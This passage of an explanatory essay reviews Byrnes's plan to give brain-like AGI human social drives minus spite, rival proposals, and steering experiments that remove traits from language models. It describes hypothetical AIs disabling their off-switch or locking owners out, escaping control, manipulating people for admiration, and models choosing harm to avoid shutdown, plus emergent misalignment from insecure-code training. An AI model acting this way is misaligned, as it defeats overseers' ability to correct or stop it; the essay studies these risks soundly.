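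Byrnes now suspects that different groups of cells in the hypothalamus control the friendly pair and the hostile pair. In the discussion of *Social drives 2* (2025), he guesses that the two groups inhibit each other, like the neighbouring groups of neurons that are active when an animal is hungry and when it is full. Nobody has found these friend and enemy cells, but the cells for care and for killing in mice have a similar arrangement. His current view is between his first two. The friendly and hostile rewards would work by similar mechanisms but have partly separate machinery, which is the first condition for safe removal.

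### Fixing the setting at "friend"

The programmer of a brain-like machine could keep the setting above zero. Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward would then never occur, while sympathy and approval would work as before. This is like preventing the welfare tradeoff ratio from falling below zero, except that it happens earlier, while the machine is learning what to want. Byrnes thinks the two hostile rewards can and should be left out. He isn't worried that such a machine would fail to stand up to bullies, because it could oppose them out of sympathy for their victims.

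This answer is less convincing when the person being punished has broken a rule without hurting anyone. A reader of *Social drives 2* asked why people would start punishing harmless offences, such as wearing the wrong clothes, if they only wanted approval. Punishing an offender wins approval only where people already see punishment as a sign of good values. Byrnes replied that the custom starts with the enemy setting. Suppose two sisters must share a takeaway, but one wants pizza and the other sushi. Each makes the other's evening worse, so each starts to treat the other as an enemy. Everyone learns from such quarrels that people get angry about things they dislike. Carol can then get angry with a liar to show Doris, whom she admires, that she values honesty.

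A machine that saw everyone as a friend wouldn't start the custom of punishing liars, but it would live among people who already have it. It could learn that punishing liars wins approval, and do so without any anger. Byrnes thinks people sometimes punish this way too. Removing spite might therefore leave much of the punishment in place, which would reassure people who want the machine to uphold rules but disappoint anyone who expects it never to hurt people.

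Fixing the setting wouldn't remove envy either. In Byrnes's sketch of envy, an unhappy person finds it unpleasant that someone else is happy, even if the other person isn't an enemy. In a 1988 paper quoted by a reader of *Social drives 1*, Tesser and others wrote that being outdone at something that matters to us is more threatening when the winner is close to us. A designer would have to remove envy separately, and Byrnes's doubt about fairness would apply to that change.

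The same reader pointed out that people can admire a rival or feel compassion for an injured enemy soldier. On mixed feelings, Byrnes told someone else that a person can seem like a friend or an enemy depending on what we notice about them, and that we can switch rapidly between the two. This may be right, but it makes the theory hard to test, because almost any mixture of kindness and hostility could count as rapid switching.

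A machine without enemies might still be callous, because it could avoid the unpleasantness of sympathy by ignoring the sufferer, much as some of Elaine's observers left the room. Fixing the setting at "friend" stops the machine from treating the sufferer as an enemy, but *Social drives 1* lists four other ways in which people avoid sympathy. They can pay no attention to the sufferer, fail to see him as a person, treat him as unimportant, or persuade themselves that he is fine.

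### Emotions the machine has never had

Byrnes's main worry about leaving out spite is that the machine might misread people. If the predictors that detect other people's feelings learn from one's own, a machine that had never felt spite would have no experience of it to train them on. It might not understand why a woman is beaming after a neighbour who cheated her has lost his job.

In 2025 Byrnes thought that machines might therefore need some spite, either at a very low level or only during training. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* keeps these options but adds that designers might be able to leave spite out and solve the problem without copying the brain. For example, the machine could watch many videos and form its own concepts for predicting how people behave. Programmers would then look inside it for the concepts that correspond to human emotions, and label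 them.

The labels create a dilemma. If the programmers keep training the machine on new labels, it will eventually encounter situations, perhaps involving new technology, in which the labels no longer match what the programmers meant. If they stop, the old labels will lose their meaning as the machine's understanding of the world changes.

People who have never felt pain still respond to pictures of injuries, which gives some reason for hope. They may be drawing on other bad experiences, but a machine without spite could have those as well. Byrnes's circuit also mainly requires detecting whether someone is pleased or displeased, and a machine could detect that Tom was happy even if it misidentified the reason for his smile.

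According to Byrnes's theory, the hostile desires that temporary spite created in a machine would fade once hurting people stopped being rewarding, but only if the machine kept learning. If its learning stopped at the end of training, it might keep those desires.

Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy needs no innate social drive, because it arises naturally as a brain learns what is rewarding. On this view, someone who has learned that her own injuries are bad will also respond badly to other people's, because the situations are similar. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes replies that the situations aren't very similar, and that people easily learn to feel differently about similar things, such as tofu and feta. If Millidge is right, a machine's kindness would come from its concern for itself, so a designer who removed that concern might remove the kindness too. On Byrnes's view,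 the designer would have to reward kindness separately.

### Why sympathy isn't enough

A machine with only Sympathy Reward would have no spite, but Byrnes thinks it would be dangerous if it were powerful. It would want people to feel pleasure whether or not they agreed to the method, so it might, for example, strap everyone to tables and give them heroin.

Suppose Tom gets 5 units of pleasure an hour from his garden and would get 9 from a drug that he doesn't want. Forcing it on him would cause 20 units of distress at the start. The extra 4 units an hour would make up for that distress after five hours, so a machine that plans further ahead than that will give him the drug. Tom's refusal counts only because being overruled upsets him, so it wouldn't count at all if the machine could drug him without his noticing.

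Byrnes thinks sympathy gives people a weaker form of the same motive. It gives us some inclination to slip antidepressants into an unhappy person's drink, and he suggests it contributed to lobotomies. Approval Reward usually overrides this inclination, because it makes people care about following norms and respecting each other's wishes. If so, human kindness combines two motives that sometimes conflict, and a designer who copied only the more obviously altruistic one would get a machine that few people would call kind.

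The machine would therefore need a balance between them. Byrnes presents this as a debate between an optimist and a pessimist. The optimist says that very strong sympathy leads to forced pleasure and very weak sympathy does nothing, so some strength in between should work. The pessimist replies that nobody knows what that strength is, and worries that the machine could keep following social norms while gradually changing them, until forcing pleasure on people became acceptable. The optimist expects a machine with foresight to notice this and object. Byrnes concludes that the problem could well occur but isn't unsolvable in principle.

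### Status-seeking and norm-following

*Social drives 2* traces many kinds of behaviour to Approval Reward, including wanting credit, trying to avoid blame, seeking the admiration of people one considers important, following the norms those people like, and enforcing those norms on others. People can also get a weak form of the reward by imagining how they would look to someone they admire. Byrnes guesses that people may do this 10,000 times a day, and he thinks pride comes from it. This imagined approval may lead people to follow a norm even when nobody could find out they had broken it.

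This makes it harder to choose what to leave out. Byrnes lists status-seeking, along with bloodlust and teenage angst, among the traits we probably don't want in AGI. But if at least the milder forms of status-seeking come from the same reward as norm-following, rather than from a separate mechanism, a designer who deleted that reward to prevent status-seeking would also remove the respect for people's wishes that keeps sympathy in check.

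One kind of status-seeking, the pursuit of dominance, may be easier to remove. In the discussion of *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien*, Byrnes says that the pursuit of prestige comes mainly from Approval Reward, while the pursuit of dominance comes mainly from a separate drive to be feared. This would explain how some sociopaths can care little about approval but still want power. He suspects that sociopathy stems from low physiological arousal, which would weaken all four rewards and so reduce spite as well as kindness. That prediction fits poorly with weak evidence from Decety's scans that some psychopathic prisoners enjoy imagining other people in pain.

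Compassion and the desire for approval can differ in strength even when one circuit produces both. Byrnes imagines a person, Phoebe, who barely reacts when she glimpses someone or overhears a voice but reacts strongly to eye contact. Her circuit is active mainly when other people are thinking about her, so she develops a strong desire for admiration and weaker compassion. Training could have a similar effect on a machine. Byrnes expects that watching videos could give it Sympathy Reward but not Approval Reward, because the people in them don't know it exists. To develop a desire for approval, it would have to talk to people who could judge it. A designer might therefore be able to adjust the two motives separately by choosing the machine's experiences, even if no part of the machine belonged to only one of them.

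Wanting approval may also fail to reliably restrain a powerful machine. People behave well partly because they might get caught, but a machine much more capable than its makers could lie without that risk. If it wanted admiration, it could manipulate people into adoring it. Byrnes takes this seriously, but he doubts that fear of getting caught fully explains honesty, because he himself worries about lying even when the other person wouldn't mind, yet happily annoys people by disagreeing with them in public. He concludes that he is mainly protecting his view of himself as an honest person, and that this kind of pride can survive a large imbalance of power if it develops in the right way.

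Byrnes doesn't think rewarding a machine with people's approval is the right way to make it honest, because it would probably learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest. He would rather start with an innate dislike of confusion, which might grow into pride in finding out the truth and explaining it to others. He believes this is how he became honest himself, but one person's introspection is slim evidence for such a high-stakes plan. He expects the plan to fail and prefers it only because the alternatives seem worse.

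### Separable drives without evolved modules

Byrnes rejects evolved modularity, which Cosmides and Tooby defend, because he believes the cortex learns all its concepts from scratch. In his view, genes can't make people want status as such, because status is an abstract concept that each brain has to learn. He compares this with editing the code that trains an image classifier. No edit could make the trained classifier misidentify only the tyres of one model of car.

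Byrnes proposes separate innate circuits for play, loneliness, love, lust and the wish to be feared. This is consistent with his denial that evolution put specialised knowledge into the brain's learning subsystem, because he thinks these and many other specialised circuits are in the steering subsystem. Cosmides and Tooby would probably accept most of his claim about the steering subsystem, but they disagree with him about how much of human reasoning those circuits leave to learning.

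Even if the drives are separate, people may learn motives that combine several of them. Ruth's wish to take Tom to hospital might come from sympathy, a desire for his approval and a liking for company together. Byrnes warns against expecting one innate circuit for each English word such as "altruism". Deleting one drive could therefore weaken several motives, including some that the programmer wanted to keep.

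### Simpler proposals

Jeff Hawkins, a computer designer who studies the cortex, proposes removing much more. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he argues that an intelligent machine should copy the neocortex, which models the world, and leave out most of the older parts of the brain, which he considers the source of fear, aggression and the urge to reproduce. A model of the world has no goals, so Hawkins accepts that designers will have to supply them. But the older parts include the hypothalamus and brainstem. If Byrnes is right that compassion begins there, Hawkins's design would leave out kindness as well as spite, and designers would have to add kindness separately.

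In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that the human wish to dominate comes from how our ancestors evolved and not from intelligence, so a machine won't have it unless someone builds it in. This is plausible for a wish to dominate for its own sake, but a machine could also want power as a means to something else.

LeCun has since proposed machines that can only pursue the goals people give them, within fixed limits that serve as their instincts. In 2025 he named empathy and submission to humans as two of these limits. But a kind person isn't always submissive, and empathy would conflict with submission if someone ordered the machine to hurt somebody else.

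He was responding to Geoffrey Hinton, who wants AI to have maternal instincts because a baby can strongly influence a much more intelligent and powerful mother. Hinton thinks capable machines will develop selfish aims, such as staying alive and gaining control, whatever their designers do, so he wants them to care about people more than about those aims. But mothers also attack to protect their young, as mice do, and usually care more about their own children than about anyone else's. A machine that treated its owner as its baby might be dangerous to other people.

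David Jilk, Seth Herd, Stephen Read and Randall O'Reilly suggest in *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety* (2017) that a brain-like machine may need social drives to become intelligent. They would install these drives and then raise the machine in a loving human family. Byrnes agrees that the family alone wouldn't be enough, since some chimpanzees raised with great affection have still badly injured the people who raised them. He thinks such an upbringing would probably work with the right drives, but a machine that thought a thousand times faster than people would spend most of its childhood waiting for them to respond.

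In *Mammalian Value Systems* (2017), Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay start from the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp's work on the emotional systems mammals share, including care and play but also rage and fear. They suggest that these systems could give a machine a first approximation of what people value. The machine would have to know about rage to understand people, but it wouldn't have to feel it. Byrnes's worry about missing emotions is a reason to doubt that a machine could understand rage without feeling it.

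| Proposal | What the machine keeps | What it leaves out | What it assumes about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Sympathy and approval | Schadenfreude and provocation | Friendly and hostile rewards are separable |
| Hawkins | The neocortex's ability to model the world | Most drives from the old brain | Intelligence doesn't depend on those drives |
| Zador and LeCun | Intelligence | The wish to dominate | Dominance comes from evolution, not intelligence |
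| LeCun | Empathy and submission | Any goal that people haven't given it | Instincts act as fixed limits on behaviour |
| Hinton | Maternal care | Nothing in particular | Care can outweigh self-interest |
| Jilk and colleagues | Basic social drives | Drives that would make it unsafe | Social drives support both learning and kindness |
| Sarma and Hay | Knowledge of mammalian values | No specific motive | Human values build on emotions that mammals share |

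### Self-preservation as a means

A machine may protect itself even if its designers left out every self-protective drive. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that staying in operation helps with almost any goal. In a public exchange with LeCun and Zador in 2019, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that.

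Suppose a robot is sent to fetch coffee, and its owner switches it off before it arrives on 10 of every 100 trips. If the robot disabled the switch first, the delay would make it fail on 1 trip in 100, but its success rate would rise from 90 to 99 per cent. If its only goal is to fetch coffee, it will disable the switch, even with no fear of death or wish for power.

LeCun replied that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee, and that no sensible designer would leave out safeguards. A penalty for disabling the switch can work as a safeguard in this example. If a delivery is worth 1 and the penalty is 0.2, disabling the switch is worth 0.79 on average and leaving it alone is worth 0.90. But the robot could avoid the penalty by locking the door so that its owner can't reach the switch. The designer would have to foresee every such trick or find a rule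 that covered them all, and both become harder as the machine becomes more intelligent.

Byrnes accepts that any machine that cares only about future results will have this problem, however kind the results it wants. Sympathy alone would give it a reason to resist being switched off, since it couldn't make people happy afterwards. He proposes also giving it desires about its own conduct, such as pride in being honest and helpful. A robot that didn't want to be the kind that locks people out would have a reason to leave the door open, even if it delivered less coffee as a result.

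A reader of *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* suggested making machines averse to risk instead, so that they would prefer a small, certain reward for cooperating to a gamble on taking over. Byrnes replied that cooperation may not be the safer choice. If the machine thinks that another company's AI will soon destroy it, and that people won't act on its advice, it might consider it safer to escape and deal with the threat itself.

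### A machine unlike any person

If a machine were like a person in every respect, we could predict its behaviour by looking at people. But a brain-like AGI would have a different body and upbringing, might be far more intelligent, and would probably have an imperfect copy of human drives. Byrnes thinks its designers would instead need a detailed theory of how drives and experience combine to produce adult motives, which doesn't exist yet. Leaving out spite would make the machine less like a person, and so make its designers more dependent on that theory.

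He hopes to learn more from differences between people. If some adults are more honest or compassionate than others partly because their innate drives differ in strength, comparing them could show what happens when one drive is weaker and the rest are normal. But such comparisons would cover only the range of motives found in people, and some of the machines he has in mind would have no spite at all.

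Even a successful design might not last. Byrnes expects that if many groups could build AGI, competition would push them to replace generous machines with selfish and ruthless ones. A company that had removed spite and selfishness from its machines might then have a commercial reason to restore some of the selfishness.

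## Removing a character trait from a language model

Nobody has built the kind of machine Byrnes's plan is for, but researchers can already try to remove a trait from a language model, a program trained first to continue text and then to answer questions. Their experiments bear on the fourth condition for safe removal, that the separation holds in the artificial learner.

A language model has no innate drives. It learns to write like a kind or a spiteful person from text that people wrote, so a trait here is just a pattern in its answers. The experiments therefore show how separable traits are in a trained network, but they are not evidence about human psychology.

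### Finding a direction and subtracting it

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces lists of numbers called activations. Researchers find the direction for a trait by averaging the activations for answers that show the trait and subtracting the average for answers that don't. They can then steer the model by adding this direction to the activations while it writes, which usually strengthens the trait, or by subtracting it, which usually weakens the trait.

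Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the activations average (6, 4) in flattering answers and (2, 4) in frank ones. The direction for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is then the difference, (4, 0). If they average (5, 6) in warm answers and (2, 2) in cold ones, the direction for warmth is (3, 4).

We score an activation on a trait by multiplying its numbers by the matching numbers in the trait's direction, adding the products, and dividing by the direction's length. The warmth direction, (3, 4), has a length of 5, so an activation of (5, 5) scores (15 + 20) ÷ 5 = 7 for warmth.

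| | Activation | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | (5, 5) | 5 | 7 |
| After subtracting (4, 0) | (1, 5) | 1 | 4.6 |
| After subtracting (4, −3) | (1, 8) | 1 | 7 |

Subtracting the sycophancy direction lowers sycophancy by 4 and warmth by 2.4. Warmth falls 60 per cent as much because the overlap between the two directions (the cosine of the angle between them) is 0.6. If they were at right angles, the overlap would be zero and warmth wouldn't change.

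Subtracting along a direction at right angles to warmth avoids this, as the last row shows, but the change then has a length of 5 instead of 4. The more the directions overlap, the longer the change has to be. With an overlap of 0.87, it would be about twice as long as a plain subtraction, and large changes tend to make a model's answers incoherent.

*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) measured this side effect in a small model, Llama 2 7B Chat. Subtracting the sycophancy direction cut sycophancy from 85 to 46 per cent, but also cut warmth from 61.5 to 26.5 per cent. Adding the warmth direction at the same time raised warmth only to 30 per cent. A method that gives each trait its own coordinate raised it to 43 per cent, still well below its original level.

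The examples used to define a direction may cause part of the problem. Ogasawara and colleagues had hardly any examples that the model represented as warm but not sycophantic. If most of the warm examples are also flattering, the warmth direction will contain some flattery, even if the model could represent the two traits separately. Their direction for seeking power also has an overlap of 0.75 with their direction for corrigibility, which normally means accepting correction. These two traits sound more like opposites, so the wording of the test questions may explain part of the overlap.

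The overlap between two directions is also only a rough guide to how steering one trait will change the other. In *PERSONA* (2026), the directions for nervousness and carelessness had a correlation of 0.6, but steering a model towards nervousness changed its carelessness by only 18 per cent as much as its nervousness. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that removing the overlap between the directions for five broad personality traits, by setting them at right angles, made steering much less effective, perhaps because the traits rely on shared meanings that the model needs to write coherently.

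### Steering during training

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues found directions for traits including evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). To weaken a trait, researchers can subtract its direction while a model answers, or add it while the model trains on examples of the trait. If the activations already contain the trait, training builds less of it into the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. When the researchers then stop adding the direction, the trait should be weaker than it would have been. In a follow-up, Chen and Andy Arditi recommended adding the direction during training, which they call preventative steering, because it preserved accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

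Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tried both methods on sycophancy and hallucination in three models. Another language model scored the answers for each trait and for coherence. Trait scores in the original models ranged from 4 to 34 per cent, and subtracting a direction from those models reduced the scores to below 6 per cent. Coherence fell to 40 per cent for hallucination in Llama but stayed above 89 per cent in every other case.

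For preventative steering, they trained the models on examples of each trait. Without the added direction, this training raised trait scores to between 89 and 100 per cent. The table shows the results at the strongest setting. The last two columns give the percentage of attacks in HarmBench, a standard safety test, that got the model to comply with a harmful request.

| Model | Trait trained | Trait score with steering | Successful attacks without steering | Successful attacks with steering |
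|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Sycophancy | 28 | 8 | 12 |
| Qwen 7B | Sycophancy | 60 | 20 | 14 |
| Qwen 14B | Sycophancy | 76 | 48 | 48 |
| Llama 8B | Hallucination | 95 | 61 | 22 |
| Qwen 7B | Hallucination | 77 | 72 | 4 |
| Qwen 14B | Hallucination | 70 | 91 | 6 |

Within each series of tests, MMLU accuracy varied by no more than 2.1 percentage points, so a designer who checked only general ability would have seen almost no side effects. But adding the hallucination direction changed how the models responded to harmful requests far more than it changed hallucination. Much of this change may have restored refusals that training on made-up facts seems to have weakened. Perhaps hallucination and helping with harmful requests are linked because both involve answering when the model should decline.

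In these runs, the side effect mostly made the models safer, but the Llama model trained on sycophancy became slightly easier to attack. Each result comes from a single run, so that small change could be due to chance. The safety gains after hallucination training were much larger and occurred in all three models, although another safety test showed less improvement.

### Malice from insecure code

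In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to respond to coding requests with code that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that such a model can still refuse direct requests for harmful help, so it hasn't simply lost its restraint.

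*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the result and found that training on bad advice about health, law, money or car maintenance had the same effect. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when a user asked for quick ways to make money. Training on good advice didn't cause this. A model also became malicious when the researchers rewarded it for wrong answers without showing it examples of them. A reward carries much less information than a written example, so the model had probably already learned to write maliciously before this training brought it out.

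To find what had changed inside GPT-4o, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into many features, each with its own direction. Out of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that most strongly controlled the malice. The strongest, called the "toxic persona", is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model malicious, and subtracting it made the retrained versions less malicious.

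In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four other models. Steering a single feature could make a model behave maliciously in up to 62 per cent of its answers, or bring a malicious model almost back to normal. When they searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

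Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its training text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it. A villain who gives dangerous advice about brakes is probably also cruel, greedy and dishonest. Real people can be greedy without being cruel, but a model that has learned these traits from stories may link them. Training a model to be a little greedier might therefore make it crueller too, even if greed and cruelty have separate circuits in the human brain.

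The tendency of traits to change together can also help the designer. Further training on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the malice in a model trained on insecure code, and training on correct health advice worked nearly as well. But the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The habit of writing insecure code had partly survived the loss of the broad malice, so the two are at least partly separable.

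Malice also has several parts. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona made it recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it less accurate, while steering it with a sarcasm feature could make it give false answers. Training still tends to change these parts together. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules but found no strong case in which a model learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. The activation changes on the training task also overlapped considerably with those on the test questions.

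### Generosity and selfishness in money games

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, computed an altruism direction for the model Qwen 2.5-7B from its altruistic and non-altruistic answers to 50 moral dilemmas. They then had it play the dictator game, in which one player divides $100 and the other has no say. The model gave away $15 on average without steering and $55 when they added three times the altruism direction.

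Lowering the weight in the toy model makes a person steadily less kind, but subtracting the altruism direction from the language model did not have a steady effect. Subtracting up to twice the direction made the model slightly more selfish, but subtracting more made it give more again. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions. This is possible, but the model gave so little to begin with that it had little room to become more selfish. Adding or subtracting a large multiple of the direction also made its answers less coherent. It gave reasons that didn't match its choices and occasionally switched between English and Chinese, so the increase in giving may just be a sign of disruption.

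Steering also changed what the model wrote more than what it did, so judging the steering by the text alone would be misleading. In one game, the model had cost another player $100 and could offer compensation. Adding five times the altruism direction tripled the altruism ratings that another model gave the answers, but raised the compensation offered by only 50%. In a trust game with a partner who had betrayed it, adding a forgiveness direction made the model write more forgivingly but send less money. It explained that small amounts were a careful way to rebuild trust.

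In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a direction for generosity by comparing Llama 3.1 8B's activations when they told it that it was a "generous" decision maker with those when they told it that it was a "selfish" one. They derived the direction from the dictator game, but it also worked in other games. As the investor in a trust game, the model sent 16.4 per cent of its money without steering, 43.2 per cent when they added the direction, and 2.8 per cent when they subtracted it. Its answers to three arithmetic puzzles barely changed, so the direction wasn't simply changing every number the model wrote.

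But the direction may represent fairness more than altruism. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Adding the direction made the model offer more as the proposer and demand more as the responder. An altruist would have no reason to demand more, because rejecting an offer hurts both players, but someone who insists on equal shares might well do so. A designer who added this direction to make a model more generous would therefore also make it demand more for itself.

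Like most of the money experiments with people, these games are less informative about spite. *IDEEA* (2026) at least treats competitiveness and self-interest as different targets for steering. Its competitive player tries to maximise its advantage over the other player, its self-interested player maximises its own payoff, and a third player maximises the total. In the toy model, their weights are −1, 0 and 1. But if the sum to be divided is fixed, the competitive and self-interested players will both keep everything.

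### Self-preservation

In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering could weaken a model's self-preservation. They wrote 1,000 scenarios with the help of a language model. In each, an AI system could either act ethically and probably be shut down, or harm people to keep itself running. In three small models, adding a direction for self-preservation led to more harmful choices, and subtracting it led to fewer. Stronger steering may have affected the models' overall performance.

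The researchers also added a reminder to the scenarios that fulfilling the mission mattered most, which the system couldn't do once it was shut down. Harmful choices rose from 8 to 46 per cent in Qwen3-8B and roughly doubled in the other two models. The models may have been protecting themselves in order to fulfil the mission, like Russell's coffee robot. But the reminder also called a system that had been shut down a "useless entity", so they may instead have been imitating characters who fear death.

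If a model protects itself mainly for the sake of its mission, subtracting the self-preservation direction does not remove that reason, and a more capable model might act on it again.
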